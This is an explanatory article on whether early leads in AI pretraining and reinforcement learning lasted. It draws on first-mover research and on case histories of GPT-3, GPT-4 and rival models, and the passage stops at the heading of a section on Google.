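# First-mover advantage in frontier AI development: whether early leads in pretraining and reinforcement learning have lasted

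## What counts as a first-mover advantage in AI development?

A first-mover advantage is the benefit a firm gets from entering a market before its competitors. In artificial intelligence (AI), people use the phrase more loosely to mean whatever a laboratory gains by being first to make a new training method work at large scale. OpenAI was first in this sense with the language model GPT-3 in 2020, and again in 2024 with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Google's researchers published the Transformer, the network design behind most current language models, in 2017. DeepMind, the London laboratory Google bought in 2014, built the first program to beat top professionals at the board game Go.

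OpenAI and Google, which now includes DeepMind, succeeded early and still build some of the strongest models. But both also have a great deal of money and employ many of the field's best researchers, so they might be just as strong today even if another company had been first.

### How developers train a language model

A language model is a large mathematical function whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, software shows the model a stretch of text and has it predict the next token, which is usually a word or part of a word. After "The capital of France is", the model gives a probability to every possible next token. The software then adjusts the parameters to make "Paris" slightly more likely, and it repeats this process over trillions of tokens. Predicting text well takes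 more than grammar; for example, being able to add helps a model predict the last line of a worked sum. A pretrained model therefore picks up facts and some problem-solving skill that nobody set out to teach it.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common rule of thumb estimates pretraining compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens would need about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Because better methods achieve more with the same number of operations, researchers also use effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by an efficiency factor. If a laboratory learns to reach the same capability with a third of the operations, its 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP are equivalent to 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP with the old methods. A laboratory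 can therefore take the lead by buying chips or by finding better methods, but a rival can copy a method for far less money than it would need to match the chips.

Reinforcement learning (RL) is training by trial and error. The program tries something and receives a score, called the reward, and training makes whatever earned a high reward more likely. The reward is easy to define in Go, where one player wins, but much less obvious for a chatbot. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) bases the reward on people's opinions. Raters pick the better of two answers to the same request, developers train a separate model to predict those choices, and that model's predictions serve as the reward. If a user asks how to boil an egg, a purely pretrained model may continue with three more questions about eggs, because many web pages look like that, while a model trained with RLHF gives instructions.

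Reasoning models come mostly from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. Suppose a model writes sixteen attempts at a mathematics problem and four of them reach the correct number. Training then raises the probability of the steps in those four. Over many problems, the model learns to try an approach, check it, and abandon it when it fails.

Some developers publish their models' parameters, so anyone can download these open-weight models and train them further. Customers can use a closed model only through its owner's service, but they still see its answers and can use them for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. For example, a laboratory might collect 100,000 worked solutions from a rival's model and train its own model to produce similar ones.

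### Leads in capability, resources and the market

The frontier is the highest capability any model has reached by a given date, and a frontier laboratory is one whose models are at or near it. A laboratory leads in capability when its best model does better than everyone else's on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). One can state a lead in points on such a scale or as a capability lag, the time between one developer reaching a level and another reaching it. If one laboratory reaches a score in January and a second reaches it in September, the lag is eight months. These measures generally cover only models that outsiders can test, so a laboratory with a stronger private model may be further ahead than it looks.

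A company leads in resources when it has more chips, electricity, money, data or skilled staff than its rivals. The usual measures are capital spending, the number of chips a company controls, and the training compute of its largest models. Companies disclose only part of this, so outsiders have to estimate much of the rest.

A company has the market lead if it has the most users, the most revenue, or the largest share of customer spending. A company can also lead on one of these measures but not another, since a free chatbot may have an enormous audience and lose money. In their 2012 handbook chapter, *First-mover/pioneer strategies*, the management scholars Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery note that profit is probably the most meaningful reward for being first, but that most studies use market share because it is the easiest to measure.

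A laboratory can keep one kind of lead while losing another. Suppose that in January a laboratory named Alder releases the first model trained with a new method, and a million people subscribe. Its rival Birch belongs to a large company and has five times as many chips. By October Birch has worked out the method, applied it on its larger machines, and released a better model. Birch now leads in capability as well as resources. Yet most of Alder's subscribers stay, some from habit and some because their employers signed one-year contracts, so either laboratory could accurately be described as ahead, depending on the measure.

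### Why being first can help, and why it can hurt

Lieberman and Montgomery's earlier article, *First Movers Advantages* (1988), is the standard account of the mechanisms and gives three main reasons why a pioneer might stay ahead. The first is technological leadership, which comes from accumulated experience or from winning a research or patent race. An AI laboratory would have it if it had learned things from past training runs that applied to the next one and that rivals had not yet discovered. A pioneer may also secure scarce assets before its rivals do, and a laboratory can do this by signing long contracts for chips and power and by hiring from a small pool of experienced researchers. Finally, buyers face switching costs. A business that has built its software around one company's model must test and perhaps rewrite that software before it can move to another.

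Ten years later, in *First-Mover (Dis)Advantages* (1998), Lieberman and Montgomery gave more attention to network effects, which arise when a product becomes more valuable as more people use it. For example, the chatbot with the largest audience could attract the most outside developers, whose tools would then attract more users. Lieberman and Montgomery also doubted that a firm could easily sustain an advantage gained by pre-empting rivals and hiring the best people early, because people can leave.

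Followers also have advantages. They can free-ride on the pioneer's investment, which in AI means reading its papers, hiring its staff and studying its models' outputs. They also avoid much of the uncertainty, because the pioneer has already paid for a huge training run and shown that the method works. A technological discontinuity can help them catch up, for example when a new training method makes mastery of the old one less valuable. Inertia also slows established firms. A company that depends on search advertising has some reason to hesitate over a chatbot that answers questions without showing advertisements.

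Whether pioneers or followers win depends on the market. In the 2012 chapter, Lieberman and Montgomery report that a pioneer is easiest to leapfrog where products improve quickly and customers largely agree on what makes one product better than another. AI models fit that description fairly well. They improve fast, and although people have preferences about style and price, hardly anyone wants a model that is worse at mathematics. If this account is right, leads in capability should be short, and a pioneer is more likely to gain a lasting advantage from chip contracts and customer habits.

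### How often pioneers have stayed ahead

Many early studies found a large advantage to being first. Several used PIMS, a database of businesses in which pioneers held about 29% of their markets on average. Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, suspected that these data overstated pioneers' success, because the database left out firms that had failed and relied on one informant per business to say whether it had been a pioneer. Informants described 52% of the businesses as pioneers, sometimes several in the same product category.

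To avoid counting only survivors, Golder and Tellis used accounts written while each market was forming. They drew on 450 articles from 25 periodicals and on 125 books to find the first firm to sell in each category, even if it had since been forgotten. One of their examples is a 1960s business magazine that described Howard Johnson's as a pioneer of restaurant franchising and the most fabulous success among restaurant chains. Most readers today would guess that the description referred to McDonald's.

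Golder and Tellis collected full figures for 36 categories, from cameras and chewing gum to video recorders and personal computers. They counted a pioneer as a failure if it stopped selling in the category under its original brand name. For comparison, they also tracked the "early leader", the firm with the largest market share during the market's early growth. Early leaders entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer, or five years in markets that began after the Second World War. The table gives the results.

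| | Market pioneers | Early leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 10% | 28% |
| Led the market at the time of the study | 11% | 53% |

Among pioneers that survived, the average share was 19%, so counting failed pioneers accounts for roughly half of the gap between the old estimates and the new one. The typical pioneer in the post-war categories led its market for only five years. The choice of categories was not biased against pioneers, since twelve came from a published list of brands famous for remaining market leaders and seven more were included because they had a celebrated pioneer.

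The comparison with early leaders is weaker than it looks, because a firm counts as an early leader only if it has already won a growing market, so its low failure rate is partly built into the definition. The figure for pioneers doesn't have this problem, but it depends on how the market is defined. Golder and Tellis treat Xerox as a late entrant to copying machines, behind 3M's Thermofax. Lieberman and Montgomery object that Thermofax needed coated paper and that Xerox could equally count as the pioneer of plain-paper copying. Golder and Tellis had anticipated this kind of objection, arguing that if the category can always be narrowed, every leader becomes the pioneer of something and no evidence could count against the theory.

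The same disagreement can arise over AI. If the category is all chatbots, every current laboratory is a late entrant, because ELIZA dates from 1966. Narrowing the category to chatbots that can write working software gives a very different pioneer.

Other evidence is more favorable to first movers. Money market funds are easy to copy, but a study cited in Lieberman and Montgomery's 2012 chapter found that the first fund of a kind held 29.2% of its market on average, the second 19.2% and the third 5.7%. The studies they cite on survival have mixed results. One analysis found that pioneers' profits were higher than later entrants' for 12 to 14 years and lower after that.

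Part of the disagreement comes from method. Lieberman and Montgomery describe Vanderwerf and Mahon's analysis of 90 tests for first-mover advantage, which examined four choices that might bias the result: measuring success by market share, picking industries where pioneers tend to do well, ignoring entrants' initial capabilities, and excluding firms that did not survive. The estimated chance of finding that pioneers did better was 8% for a test that made none of these choices and 99% for a test that made all four. Excluding firms that did not survive had no significant effect by itself. A history of AI that starts from today's famous laboratories to assess whether their early successes helped them has at least two of these problems, because it selects cases by their outcome and the laboratories were unusually capable from the start.

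About half of pioneers failed and one in nine still led, in a sample made up largely of consumer goods whose markets took years or decades to form. This base rate casts doubt on the assumption that being first normally wins, but it is a poor basis for estimating how many months a lead in AI should last.

### How quickly rivals find out

The better evidence on timing concerns how fast information reaches rivals. Economists call it a spillover when knowledge benefits a rival who did not pay for the research. In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield used data on 100 American firms to publish what he described as the first systematic evidence on how fast technological information leaks out. Rivals generally knew of a firm's decision to develop something within about 12 to 18 months. Details of what a new product or process was and how it worked generally leaked out within about a year.

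At that pace, a project that takes two years from decision to launch would no longer be secret by the time it reached a customer. The finding also covers processes, which is striking because a firm can hide a manufacturing process more easily than a product on sale. A recipe for training a model is much more like a process than a product.

A company can know about an invention and still be unable to make it. An AI laboratory, for example, may hear that a competitor has trained a reasoning model but lack the staff and chips to train its own. Earlier work by Mansfield, which Lieberman and Montgomery summarise, found that copying a patented innovation cost about 65% of what the pioneer had spent, and that rivals had copied 60% of such innovations within four years. Mansfield studied firms before researchers posted papers online within days of finishing them, so his copying times may be too long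 for AI where laboratories publish their work. It's harder to say whether they are too long where laboratories keep their work secret.

### Who keeps the profit

A laboratory may keep its technical lead and still earn little from its invention. Teece (1986), in *Profiting from technological innovation*, tried to explain why the gains from an innovation so often go to customers, imitators and other firms instead of the innovator. His explanation centers on complementary assets, the things a firm needs besides the invention to profit from it, such as factories, distribution and after-sales service. When imitation is easy, the profit may go to whoever owns these assets.

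Teece's *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of the paper, uses the CAT scanner as its leading example. Godfrey Hounsfield, an engineer at the British firm EMI, developed the scanner from research on pattern recognition, and Teece calls it the greatest advance in radiology since the discovery of X-rays. EMI brought it to the United States in 1973. Within six years the company had lost its market lead, and by the eighth year it had left the business to companies that entered later. IBM's personal computer, by contrast, contained little advanced technology when it appeared in 1981 but was a huge success.

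Teece first asks how well the inventor can protect the technology, whether by patents, by secrecy, or because the know-how is tacit and hard to pass on without a demonstration. A well-protected inventor has time to build or buy the complementary assets it needs. Strong protection is the exception, though, so he next asks whether the industry has settled on a dominant design, a basic form of the product that most producers adopt. Before it does, firms compete over designs, volumes are small, and complementary assets matter little. Afterwards, firms compete on price and scale. If the design is easy to copy, success then depends on access to complementary assets, and an inventor without them will struggle.

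Teece gives the simplex algorithm, a mathematical procedure for finding the best solution to certain planning problems, as an example of a technology that is almost impossible to protect. A training method for AI is also a mathematical procedure. Once a method is known, any laboratory with suitable chips can try it, and the chips that ran last year's method will usually run this year's. That favours companies that already own data centres and have a billion people using their other products. Tacit know-how, such as how to keep a very large training run from going wrong, gives the inventor some protection for as long as the people who have it do not leave.

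### Telling an early start from deep pockets

Lieberman and Montgomery warn that a pioneer may do well because of the skills that allowed it to be first, in which case the timing itself added nothing. An early lead in AI should therefore count as a first-mover advantage only if being early explains the laboratory's later position better than its money, staff or chips do.

One way to apply the test is to look for a laboratory with similar resources that started later. If it reached the same position, the early start probably made little difference. Researchers also use statistics to estimate a developer effect, popularly called "secret sauce", which is the part of a model's performance explained by who built it after allowing for compute and release date. A large developer effect would suggest that a laboratory knows something its rivals don't, but it would not show that being first was the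 reason.

The effects of timing and money are hard to separate when being early brought in the money. According to the 2012 chapter, Samsung needed a large allocation of outside resources to become good at making memory chips. It then earned high profits at the start of each new generation of chips, while it had few competitors, and spent them on being first to the next. Because these early leads produced much of Samsung's later wealth, that wealth should not be counted as a rival explanation for its success. The same reasoning applies to AI laboratories. Chips that Alder bought with money from investors who would have stayed away without its January release are evidence that timing mattered, while chips that Birch's parent company could have bought anyway are evidence against the importance of timing.

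## How long did OpenAI's early lead in pretraining last?

OpenAI has led in pretraining twice, with GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-4 in 2023. In between, DeepMind and Google both trained better models than GPT-3. By the usual measures, DeepMind took seven months to pass GPT-3, and rivals took nine to sixteen months to match GPT-4. These figures depend heavily on whether the count starts at the end of training or at publication.

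### The case for building larger models

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 40 gigabytes of text. It could attempt tasks that nobody had trained it to do, but was usually bad at them. GPT-2 got only 4% on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3. It was also easy to copy. Graduate students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 using computing time that Google gave researchers for free.

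At the time, most laboratories got better results from fine-tuning, which means pretraining a model of moderate size and then training it further on thousands of examples of a single task. A company that wanted a better translator had little reason to spend millions of dollars on a bigger GPT-2. Models still grew, and by early 2020 NVIDIA had trained one with 8 billion parameters, Google one with 11 billion and Microsoft one with 17 billion. OpenAI then went straight to 175 billion.

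Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, had measured how a model's loss falls as training gets bigger. Loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so lower is better. A loss of 3 corresponds to a typical probability of about 5%, and a loss of 2.1 to about 12%. The team trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss followed a power law in each of three quantities:

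| What limits the model | Law | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters, N | L = (N₀/N)^α | 0.076 |
| Number of training tokens, D | L = (D₀/D)^α | 0.095 |
| Training compute, C, divided optimally | L = (C₀/C)^α | 0.050 |

N₀, D₀ and C₀ are constants fitted to the data. Each law holds when the other quantities are not the bottleneck. Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, whether the model starts with a million parameters or a billion. Going from GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters to 175 billion should therefore cut the loss by about 30%, if there is enough text to train on. Returns diminish because each further 5% reduction in loss takes another doubling, but the curve showed no sign of flattening.

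Kaplan and colleagues also used the laws to calculate that a developer with ten times the compute should make its model about five times larger and train it on slightly less than twice as much data. In 2022, DeepMind showed with its Chinchilla model that this split used too little data. The details of the network's design hardly mattered. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. This made scaling up a safer bet, but it also meant that OpenAI had no secret design to protect, since a rival needed mainly a standard Transformer, a lot of text and a lot of chips.

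All ten people who wrote "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also worked on GPT-3. OpenAI published that paper in January 2020 and the GPT-3 paper in May. One later estimate, which its author held with low confidence, is that GPT-3 finished training in October 2019. If so, OpenAI acted on its scaling evidence before anyone outside the company could read it.

### What GPT-3 added

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier dense model, meaning one that uses all of its parameters for every token. OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, so the rule of thumb gives a training compute of 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. OpenAI did not own a computer that could do this and used a cluster that Microsoft provided, so it depended on a partner for resources from the start.

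Brown and colleagues found that the scaling trend continued over two more orders of magnitude of compute, with only a slight departure from the predicted line. They also showed that lower loss brought useful skills. GPT-3 could often do a new task after reading a few examples in its prompt, without further training, an ability researchers call few-shot learning. On LAMBADA, a test where the model must supply the last word of a passage, its accuracy was 86.4%, against a previous record of 68.0%. Other researchers had recently argued that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude was "not the path forward", because doubling model size had improved the record on the same test by only 1.5%.

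The results were uneven, though. GPT-3 set a record for its category on TriviaQA but got 29.9% on Natural Questions, where a fine-tuned Google model with a sixteenth of the parameters got 36.6%. A researcher who cared about a particular benchmark could reasonably have read the paper in 2020 and still chosen fine-tuning. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), an account of a discussion among researchers, describes several who expected the trend to continue in much larger models. One compared the work to a particle accelerator experiment because it required several teams with different expertise.

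### How soon rivals had an equal model

In 2022, Ben Cottier spent about 500 hours on this question for Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a series of case studies. He also interviewed or wrote to about 30 experts. He called a model "GPT-3-like" if it was a dense network trained to predict text with at least 10²³ FLOP of compute. This threshold is an imperfect proxy for capability because a badly run project can waste compute. Up to September 2022, he found thirteen such models, including GPT-3. He studied nine models in depth, two of which didn't meet the definition but were interesting for other reasons.

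Cottier distinguished replication from incremental research. To count as a replication, a model had to have the same architecture as the original, be trained from random parameters, and score within 2% of the original on the same benchmarks. In incremental research, developers change the method somewhat and produce a comparable or better model. Nearly all the followers chose incremental research, probably because a copy earns less credit than a model that is larger, performs better, or works in Chinese.

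DeepMind was the quickest to catch up. It trained Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, in November and December 2020, seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3. DeepMind reported that Gopher beat the best existing language models, including GPT-3, on 100 tasks, or 81% of those it compared. It published nothing about Gopher until December 2021, so during that year outsiders would have thought OpenAI was further ahead than it was.

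The seven-month figure runs from the publication of GPT-3 to the end of training of DeepMind's model. The gap between the two publications was about a year and a half, and the gap between the ends of training was about 14 months, if GPT-3 really was finished in October 2019. Seven months is therefore too short as a measure of how long OpenAI had the better model. It is a good measure of how fast a well-equipped laboratory could respond once it knew about GPT-3, although DeepMind had already begun scaling up its language models.

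Replication took longer. Meta published OPT-175B in May 2022, 23 months after GPT-3, and *OPT* (2022) describes the two models as comparable. Cottier compared what the two projects needed. The ranges are his 90% confidence intervals, and the team sizes could be off by about half in either direction.

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute cost of the final run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
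| Total compute cost, with experiments and failures | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Project length | 92 days | 78 days |

The final run cost Meta about a seventh of what it cost OpenAI. Most of that saving came from newer chips, since Meta's NVIDIA A100s could be up to six times as efficient for this work as OpenAI's V100s. The imitators of patented products that Mansfield studied typically paid 65% of what the pioneer had spent, while Meta paid about an eighth by these estimates. However, the estimates are rough, and much of the difference came from waiting for better chips, which would have saved Meta money even if it had learned nothing from OpenAI.

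It's doubtful that OPT-175B was as good as GPT-3. Its accuracy was about 2% lower on average across the 14 benchmarks reported for both models, which only just met Cottier's threshold for a replication. People who used both models complained that OPT was much worse in practice. Cottier accepted the objection and wrote that he probably wouldn't count it as a successful replication if he were starting again. If OPT-175B is excluded, nobody had publicly replicated GPT-3 by the end of 2022, although several companies had surpassed it.

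### Conviction, compute and expertise

Google and DeepMind could have built GPT-3 first. Cottier concluded that they already had the engineers, data and chips, but did not realize before GPT-3 how useful such models would be or how predictably they would improve with scale. Their earlier training runs support this. According to Epoch AI, the first two models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP were versions of DeepMind's Go program, published in 2017, and the next at a similar scale was Meena, a chatbot that Google published in January 2020. GPT-3 used only about three times as much compute as Meena.

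Google took an estimated 18 months to surpass GPT-3 with PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model it published in April 2022. A former Google engineer told Cottier that laboratories like Google clearly had the resources for such a model even before OpenAI did, but that it was unclear whether they would have made one a priority. She also said she didn't think GPT-3's results had surprised researchers at the cutting edge, which counts somewhat against the idea that they lacked an insight. Perhaps many of them expected scaling to work, but few were willing to spend a large budget on it. At DeepMind, Geoffrey Irving, last author on the Gopher paper, said that work on larger language models had begun soon after he arrived from OpenAI in October 2019, and that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push".

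Cottier tried to estimate how early GPT-3 was. A trend line through the compute of earlier language models and other large systems suggested that a model of its size was due about two years later, but a version that allowed for unusually large projects reduced the gap to two months. A researcher at another laboratory thought GPT-3 had pushed the field forward by about a year. Cottier weighted these widely differing estimates and arrived at 11 months, with an interval of 5 to 17 months. He also guessed that without OpenAI's papers, another developer would have reached GPT-3's capabilities or discovered the scaling laws in about six months, with an interval of 1 to 18 months.

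For everyone else the main obstacle was compute, followed by expertise. Cottier estimated that projects of this kind spent 16 times as much on compute as on salaries, though the interval runs from 3 to 81. Salaries understate the problem, because few people knew how to train a model across hundreds of chips. Their experience also reduced the compute bill, as a simple formula shows. The number of operations Q available for the final training run is

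Q = (B / p) × U / (K × D)

where B is the budget and p is the list price of an operation on a rented chip running at full speed. U is the share of full speed that the team actually achieves, K is the project's total compute divided by that of the final run, and D is the share of the list price that the team pays.

At 2022 prices, a leading laboratory could train a model of GPT-3's size for about $1 million if it ran its chips at half of full speed, spent as much on experiments as on the final run, and owned the chips at an effective 30% of the rental price. A less experienced team would pay about $8.6 million if it ran chips at 30% of full speed, needed five times the compute of the final run, and rented at 63% of list price. Allowing for uncertainty, Cottier put the budgets at about $2 million for the best three to seven laboratories and $10 million for a group of four people with two years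 of relevant experience between them.

EleutherAI, a volunteer research collective, had some of the skill but not enough chips. It trained GPT-NeoX-20B on donated hardware, using roughly a third of GPT-3's compute, and finished in January 2022. Its main developer thought the team would have had a 40–50% chance of replicating GPT-3 with more compute. Cottier was more sceptical but put the chance above 20%. He was 85% confident that no university, very small company or government laboratory had built a publicly known GPT-3-like model on its own in the two years after GPT-3.

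### The diffusion cascade

OpenAI never released GPT-3's parameters, but building an equivalent model became steadily easier. Cottier calls this a "diffusion cascade", in which other developers release tools, datasets, smaller models and details of their methods. Each release gives followers part of what they need to reproduce the closed model, whether or not the developer intended to help them.

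The best example is Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's free software for training large Transformers. NVIDIA first published it in 2019 for a model based heavily on GPT-2. In 2021 it added methods for splitting a model across thousands of chips, a problem OpenAI had solved for GPT-3 without releasing its software. Meta, the Israeli startup AI21 Labs, EleutherAI and the BigScience collaboration all later used Megatron-LM code. EleutherAI also copied GPT-3's training settings from the paper instead of searching for its own, which Cottier estimates saved it about a month. Across projects, he estimates that publishing all such settings saves a follower about 8% of the compute (with an interval of 1% to 20%). That saving is modest, and the GPT-3 paper probably helped rivals largely by showing that a model of that size was worth building.

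OpenAI tried to limit this effect. It held the paper back for several months, by Cottier's estimate, and deliberately wrote it in a dull way. The attention came in July 2020, when people with early access to GPT-3 through OpenAI's service began posting examples of it writing working code. In about a week, Google searches for GPT-3 rose from almost nothing to their peak for the year. Cottier ranked publicity as the factor that most sped up followers, ahead of donated compute and free software. A pioneer that sells access to its model can hardly avoid showing rivals what to build, because attracting customers means showing how good the model is.

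Cottier warns that many of his numbers could be several times too high or too low, and that he drew general conclusions from a few cases in one narrow field. The dates of the models are much more certain than his explanations for their timing.

### What became of the early builders

If experience with large models gave a lasting advantage, the laboratories that reached GPT-3's scale first should have done better afterwards. The table tracks the main developers of models at that scale, in order of publication. "Leading group" means the developers of the best closed models and the best open-weight models.

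| Builder | Model and date published | Compared with GPT-3 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei and partners | PanGu-alpha, April 2021 | Worse; a sixth of the compute | Outside the leading group |
| Naver (South Korea) | HyperClova, May 2021 | Possibly as good | Outside the leading group |
| AI21 Labs (Israel) | Jurassic-1-Jumbo, August 2021 | Similar in size and design | Outside the leading group |
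| Microsoft and NVIDIA | Megatron-Turing NLG, October 2021 | Apparently better | Strongest in data centers and chips |
| Inspur (China) | Yuan 1.0, October 2021 | Probably similar, in Chinese | Outside the leading group |
| DeepMind | Gopher, December 2021 | Better | Frontier laboratory, as part of Google |
| Baidu (China) | ERNIE 3.0 Titan, December 2021 | Probably similar, in Chinese | Outside the leading group |
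| Google | PaLM, April 2022 | Much better | Frontier laboratory |
| Meta | OPT-175B, May 2022 | Slightly worse on benchmarks | Still a large developer; matched GPT-4 in July 2024 |
| BigScience (international) | BLOOM, July 2022 | Similar in size and design | A temporary collaboration, since ended |
| Zhipu and Tsinghua University (China) | GLM-130B, August 2022 | Probably better | A few months behind the frontier |

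Speed in 2021 was a poor guide to later success. Naver and AI21 were among the quickest, but Zhipu, which was last, has done better than anyone in the table except Google. *How far behind is open-source AI?* ranks Zhipu's GLM-5.2 as the best open-weight model in mid-2026 on a combined index of tests, and finds that it reached its level 3.4 months after the first closed model did. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a study in which GLM-5.2's successor, GLM 5.3, turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks.

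Money explains some of these outcomes. GPT-4 took nearly 70 times as much compute as GPT-3. AI21 had raised $34.5 million in total when it announced its model, and BigScience relied on a French government computing grant worth about €3 million. Neither could have paid for a model on the scale of GPT-4 without a great deal of new funding. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* estimates that spending on large training runs grows by a factor of 2.4 a year and that the most advanced models now cost hundreds of millions of dollars. At that rate, a company that could just afford one generation of models would soon be far behind if it didn't increase its spending.

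But money cannot be the whole explanation, because Microsoft, Huawei, Baidu and Naver all had plenty of it. Microsoft was OpenAI's partner, so it had less need for a leading model of its own. For Naver, Baidu and Inspur, a model that worked well in Korean or Chinese may have been enough at the time. Google and Zhipu had both money (their own or their backers') and a reason to keep building general models year after year. However, this explanation rests on eleven cases whose outcomes are already known, and it would be easy to make several others fit.

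The companies missing from the table are stronger evidence. DeepSeek, Moonshot (which makes the Kimi models) and MiniMax published no GPT-3-scale model in this period, yet all three are close behind the frontier in the same comparison of open-weight models, as is Zhipu. A laboratory evidently didn't need to train a model of this size by 2022 to compete in 2026. Anthropic published no such model either, but its founders had worked on GPT-3 at OpenAI, so it effectively started with the experience.

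### How long GPT-4 stayed ahead

By 2022 OpenAI had lost its lead on at least one standard test, MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from law to physics. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-3.5 scored 70.0% on it, while Google's U-PaLM scored 70.7% and another Google model with extra tuning scored 75.2%. GPT-4 scored 86.4%. On HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, GPT-4 solved 67.0% of the problems and Google's PaLM solved 26.2%. On a simulated bar exam, GPT-4 scored at about the level of the top tenth of human test takers, while GPT-3.5 scored in the bottom tenth.

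OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, the same month that Zhipu and Tsinghua announced a model slightly better than GPT-3. OpenAI then spent months testing and adjusting GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. Epoch AI's table *Compute-intensive models* lists an estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for its training compute, as OpenAI had stopped publishing such details.

The improvement came mainly from pretraining. OpenAI gave exams to the model both before and after RLHF, and on multiple-choice questions the two versions did equally well on average. The company had also become better at forecasting. It fitted the curve

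L(C) = aCᵇ + c

to small models trained in the same way, where C is compute, b is negative, and c is the loss that no amount of compute would remove. The small models used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, which would be less than 1% of GPT-3's. Shortly after the main run began, OpenAI used the curve to predict its final loss, and the prediction was accurate. It also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve most of the HumanEval problems, from models with at most a thousandth of the compute. These forecasts were good except for the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than expected.

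This is a clearer case of learning from experience than anything in the history of GPT-3. A developer cannot adjust the settings of a huge run by trial and error because each trial would cost too much, so it has to get them right on small models and trust that they carry over. The published scaling laws showed every laboratory that performance was predictable in principle, but OpenAI still had to build training software that behaved the same way at every size.

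Rivals took about a year to catch up. The table counts months to the announcement or release of each rival model.

| Rival model | Date | After GPT-4's release | After GPT-4 finished training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini Ultra (announced) | December 2023 | 9 months | 16 months |
| Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 12 months | 19 months |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (open-weight) | July 2024 | 16 months | 23 months |

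The last column overstates the technical lead, because the rival models had also finished training some time before outsiders saw them. Google's entry is the most favorable to the company, since the public could not use Gemini Ultra until February 2024. The date for Meta comes from a later study that Cottier led at Epoch AI, which TIME reported on in 2024. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports a similar pattern on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks. On that benchmark, Claude 3 Opus was a significant advance over GPT-4, and Llama took more than a year to reach GPT-4's level.

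A stricter test gives longer lags. The research firm SemiAnalysis combined four benchmarks from each period and concluded that Llama 3.1 405B was the first open-weight model to match GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is older and weaker than GPT-4. Epoch AI counted the same Llama model as equal to the first GPT-4, so the choice of tests can change the result by a whole model generation. All of these estimates measure the lag behind a fixed model, but OpenAI had released GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o before Llama 3.1 appeared. By SemiAnalysis's count, DeepSeek matched GPT-4o only in December 2024.

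Wider belief in scaling may have shortened OpenAI's second lead a little. GPT-3's closest rivals appeared after 12 to 18 months, and GPT-4's after 9 to 12. If lack of conviction had been the only thing holding rivals back in 2020, the lead should have shrunk much more. GPT-4 was far more expensive to match, and Google still took most of a year, although it had the chips and by then believed in scaling. ChatGPT, which OpenAI had launched in November 2022 on GPT-3.5, also gave the company a head start in customers that didn't depend on staying ahead in pretraining.

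### The next step in pretraining

OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its next large step in pretraining, in February 2025. It was better than GPT-4, but many people had expected more. *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (2025), by the newsletter Transformer, notes that headlines had been declaring the end of scaling since the previous autumn, and that the reception of GPT-4.5 seemed to support them.

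A modest improvement is roughly in line with the original scaling laws. With Kaplan's exponent for compute, a tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about 11%, whatever the model's size. But the laws don't predict whether customers will notice the difference or whether the same money would achieve more elsewhere. By 2025, it apparently would have achieved more in post-training, the stages after pretraining that include reinforcement learning. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-5, used less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had found that extra compute brought better returns in post-training.

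OpenAI had also lost its lead in scale. In Epoch AI's dataset, the first model estimated to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP is Grok-3. Elon Musk's xAI, then less than two years old, released it in the same month as GPT-4.5. Grok-3's estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP is about 22 times the figure for GPT-4.

Training a model at GPT-4's scale has since become routine, and Epoch AI has counted more than 30 such models. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, probably used less than twice GPT-4's compute, although Epoch AI inferred this partly from the model's test scores and labels the estimate low-precision. The estimate in Lee's (2025) *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs each month* assumes that the data center is used for nothing else. Lee expected one Microsoft site in Wisconsin to manage more than 225 such runs a month by the end of 2027.

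## Why did Google, which invented the Transformer, fall behind and recover?

Google fell behind OpenAI between 2020 and 2023, mainly because it didn't concentrate its computing power on one large language model and because it kept its chatbots private. It caught up during 2024 and twice briefly had the highest-scoring model in 2025. In 2026 it fell behind again, despite spending heavily on data centers. It returned to the leading group that autumn with Gemini 4.

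### What Google had first

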